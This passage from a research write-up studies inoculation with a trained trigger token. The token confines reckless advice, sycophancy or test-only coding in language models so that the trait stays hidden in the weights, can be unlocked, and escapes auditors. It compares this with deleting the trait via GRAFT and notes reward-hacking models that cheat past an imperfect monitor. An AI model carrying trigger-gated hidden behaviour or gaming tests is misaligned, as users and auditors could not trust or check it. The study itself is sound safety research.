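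| New token, which users cannot type | 0.152 leakage, 2.0% trigger | 0.129 leakage, 1.8% trigger |

Training made the English prompt a stronger trigger and barely changed its leakage. For the new token, training lowered leakage by 0.023. That mostly makes up for switching from English, since an untrained token leaks 0.026 more than an untrained English prompt. The reduction is uncertain, because the random seeds gave clearly separate results in only three of the six combinations.

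The two rows differ in how many values were trained, as well as in whether users can type the label. An English sentence has no new vector to train, so the researchers trained a small LoRA module with 1.4 to 2.1 million values, compared with about 10,000 for the token. On Qwen, this module made over 70% of answers misaligned under the English prompt before any fine-tuning on reckless advice. The module's extra capacity might produce a strong trigger whatever the label was.

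### Hidden rather than deleted

A low trigger rate could mean that the fine-tuned model no longer has the trait, or that it still has the trait but users can't bring it out. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) treats a model as concealing an ability if a prompt, password or trigger can bring the ability back without further training. Otherwise, it treats the ability as gone, at least in this practical sense.

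By that definition, NIP conceals the trait. When Africa and Holmes put the token's vectors back into the released model, danger rose to between 0.52 and 0.55 above the untouched model's score. They also compared the probabilities of a reckless and a safe answer to the same request. With no system prompt, the fine-tuned model favoured the reckless answer much less than the untouched model did. Adding the token raised the natural log of the reckless-to-safe ratio by 32 to 72. A rise of 32 multiplies the odds by about $e^{32}\approx 80$ trillion, though these odds are for whole answers.

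The return of a trait is evidence of hiding only if the trigger wouldn't have produced the trait without the fine-tuning. In the LessWrong experiment, a model inoculated with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" gave 37% misaligned answers when that sentence was restored. The untouched model gave 40% under the same sentence, so the 37% isn't evidence of a hidden trait. On Qwen and Gemma, NIP's token made reckless answers at most slightly more likely before fine-tuning, so the recklessness that returns with the token must come from the fine-tuning.

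The results with the copied word support the same conclusion. Typing "thing" restored nearly the full trait on Qwen and Gemma, although those models also behaved well without it. In each case, fine-tuning under a label had left the trait in the weights, and users could bring it out only if a word they typed could stand in for the label.

GRAFT, from *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), is designed to delete the unwanted trait instead of hiding it. It adds two small sets of new weights to the model. Examples flagged as bad update only the first set, and other examples update both. The developer deletes the first set before release. In Africa and Holmes's tests on sports advice, GRAFT leaked less than NIP on all three models, and the danger score on Qwen fell from 0.87 with the extra weights to 0.09 without them.

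The deletion also removed some of the wanted trait. On Gemma, only 13% of sports answers kept their historical background after GRAFT, compared with 89% after NIP, because the flagged answers also contained the history. On OLMo, 76% kept it after GRAFT and 49% after NIP. GRAFT also broke down on three of the additional combinations of task and model.

Ward and colleagues designed GRAFT for settings where a monitor misses some of the bad examples, which these tests didn't include. In one of their experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model learned arithmetic puzzles through reinforcement learning, with a monitor that could detect only one of several ways to cheat. Deleting the extra weights nearly eliminated cheating of every kind. The model's solve rate was still about 16 percentage points higher than before training, so deletion doesn't always remove the wanted skill.

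It can be hard to confirm that a deletion was complete. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues that methods for removing knowledge can stop a model from outputting that knowledge while its hidden states still contain it.

Some developers may prefer to hide a trait rather than remove it. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) argue for hiding knowledge that has both legitimate and dangerous uses, such as virology. They put a special token before hazardous sentences during training, then trained the model to answer hazardous questions when the token was present and refuse them when it was absent. In a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 79% to 18%, while accuracy on harmless subjects fell only from 80% to 74%. Training on refusals alone cut hazardous accuracy to 2% but also cut harmless accuracy to 48%. Across 24 further training runs,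 models that answered more hazardous questions correctly with the token tended to be better at refusing only the hazardous questions without it (a correlation of 0.54).

In both methods, the safety of the released model depends on who controls the inputs. Anyone with NIP's weights and its two vectors can restore the trait, and an auditor who receives only the released model cannot test how it behaves with those vectors.

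### Where the token takes the model

Africa and Holmes's explanation is that the trained token puts the model into an internal state that typed text doesn't produce. They recorded hidden states just before the model answers, under the token and under about 1,040 typed system prompts. Most of these were random single tokens, and the rest included English labels and descriptions of the trait. They then calculated

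$$\text{isolation}=\frac{\text{distance from the token's state to the nearest typed state}}{\text{median distance from a typed state to its nearest typed neighbour}}$$

An ordinary prompt should score about 1. The results for sports advice were:

| State | Qwen | Gemma | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained token, after fine-tuning | 7.9 | 2.7 | 22.4 |
| Trained token, before fine-tuning | 3.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
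| Copied "thing", after fine-tuning | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Typed prompts, 95th percentile | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

Only the trained token's state ends up clearly separated from those of typed prompts on every model. On Gemma and OLMo it starts among them, so fine-tuning creates the separation. The token's embedding is a poor indicator of this separation. OLMo's token has the most isolated state, but its embedding is still close to that of "thing", with a cosine of 0.75 to 0.80. A nearest-word search would return "thing", but typing that word does not bring the trait back.

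Isolation isn't enough for containment. Isolation was 30.8 on OLMo's sycophancy task, but the model was sycophantic even without the token. The 1,040 prompts also cover only a small fraction of what people could type, so the measurements show that the token's state is unusual but not that no typed prompt could reach it.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, give separate support for looking at internal states. They inoculated two Qwen2.5 models with English prompts and tested which other prompts brought misalignment back. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a prompt's strength as a trigger had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how closely its hidden state resembled those from inoculated training, and 0.67 with its similarity in wording and meaning. When the suppressed trait was writing in capitals, the correlations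 were 0.90 and −0.24. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model family, and the researchers did not test whether altering the hidden states changed the behaviour.

### What the token means to the model

The token was supposed to stand for reckless advice, and by one standard it does. With every token except the harassment ones, the frozen model passed at least 93% of the recognition and comparison questions. The model was worse at producing the token as a name, and Gemma's sports and finance tokens scored only 0.44 to 0.65 on naming questions.

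The token also did little to cause the trait on the frozen model. The English prompt raised the log-odds of a reckless answer over a safe one by 4 to 14, multiplying the odds by 55 to 1.2 million. On Qwen, the token raised the log-odds by 0.6 to 1.6, multiplying the odds by 2 to 5. On Gemma, it had no effect. On OLMo, it had about the same effect as any one-word system prompt, including "thing".

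This is some evidence against Tan and colleagues' idea that inoculation works by making the bad answers less surprising, because NIP's token hardly does that but still confines the trait. A more likely explanation is the conditionalisation that Riché and Warncke describe. The clean examples would tie the trait more strongly to the token, because they show the model answering safely whenever the token is absent. If so, the token gets most of its meaning from the fine-tuning rather than from the exercises that defined it.

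A pilot study of 96 training runs on two smaller Qwen models shows a similar gap between using a word and recognising what it refers to. A token passed if the model could use it to recognise the trait in new answers and gave consistent answers to comparison questions. Tokens trained on question forms passed for all three concepts, though one of 18 runs fell just short. Tokens trained only on directives failed in 11 of 12 combinations of model, concept and loss. The test favours the question forms, because they train recognition and comparison, and it did not measure control. Hewitt and colleagues' directive-trained words controlled behaviour well, so a word can work as a command even if the model can't reliably recognise what it refers to.

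Africa and Holmes also asked the models what the sports token meant and collected 90 one-word answers from each. The table shows the most common answers, along with some rarer ones from Qwen.

| Model | Trained token, frozen model | Trained token, after fine-tuning | Copied "thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | imbalance (24), slight (6), risky (4), careless (3) | the (27), in (6), modern (5), reckless (3) | object (77) |
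| Gemma | understand (30), lied (19), succeed (14) | understand (20), occurred (8), happened (7) | object (90) |
| OLMo | entity (20), object (16), thing (8) | object (28), entity (16), artifact (5) | object (58), entity (27) |

Only Qwen's answers hint at danger, and few of them do. OLMo's answers describe the word that training started from. An auditor who relied on self-verbalisation would conclude that OLMo's token means something like "object", even though it unlocks reckless advice. The answers also failed a plug-in test, in which none of them raised danger by more than 0.035 above the untouched model's score when typed into the released models.

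A more readable token might be less secure, because the closer its meaning is to ordinary English, the more ways users may have to reach what it hides. When Africa and Holmes started the vectors from "dangerous" instead of "thing", the English prompt worked as a trigger again, at a rate of 23% on Gemma, and the model kept less of the wanted trait.

### Four tokens trained alike

The sports and finance results hardly depend on which token was trained. Training two more tokens per model from other random seeds changed leakage by at most 0.011. The choice of token mattered more in the coding task. The table compares four tokens for Qwen, all trained with the same recipe. The first two columns show how often the model wrote programs that pass only the test shown, first when asked to and then when not asked to.

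| Token | Trigger rate | Leakage | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.7% | 0.044 | 65% |
| Original, retrained after its files were lost | 24.6% | 0.097 | 58% |
| Second seed | 11.2% | 0.048 | 67% |
| Third seed | 29.6% | 0.137 | 47% |

Leakage varied threefold between tokens, from 0.044 to 0.137, while repeating the fine-tuning with the same token changed it by only 0.014. With every token for which a record survives, the model answered between 90% and 98% of the practice questions correctly, and that score didn't predict which tokens would leak. This is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described. Africa and Holmes also tried to predict leakage from measurements on the frozen model, but in a blind test on the sports and finance tokens they were right in only four of six cases. To choose a token, a developer would have to fine-tune the model under each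 candidate and measure the leakage.
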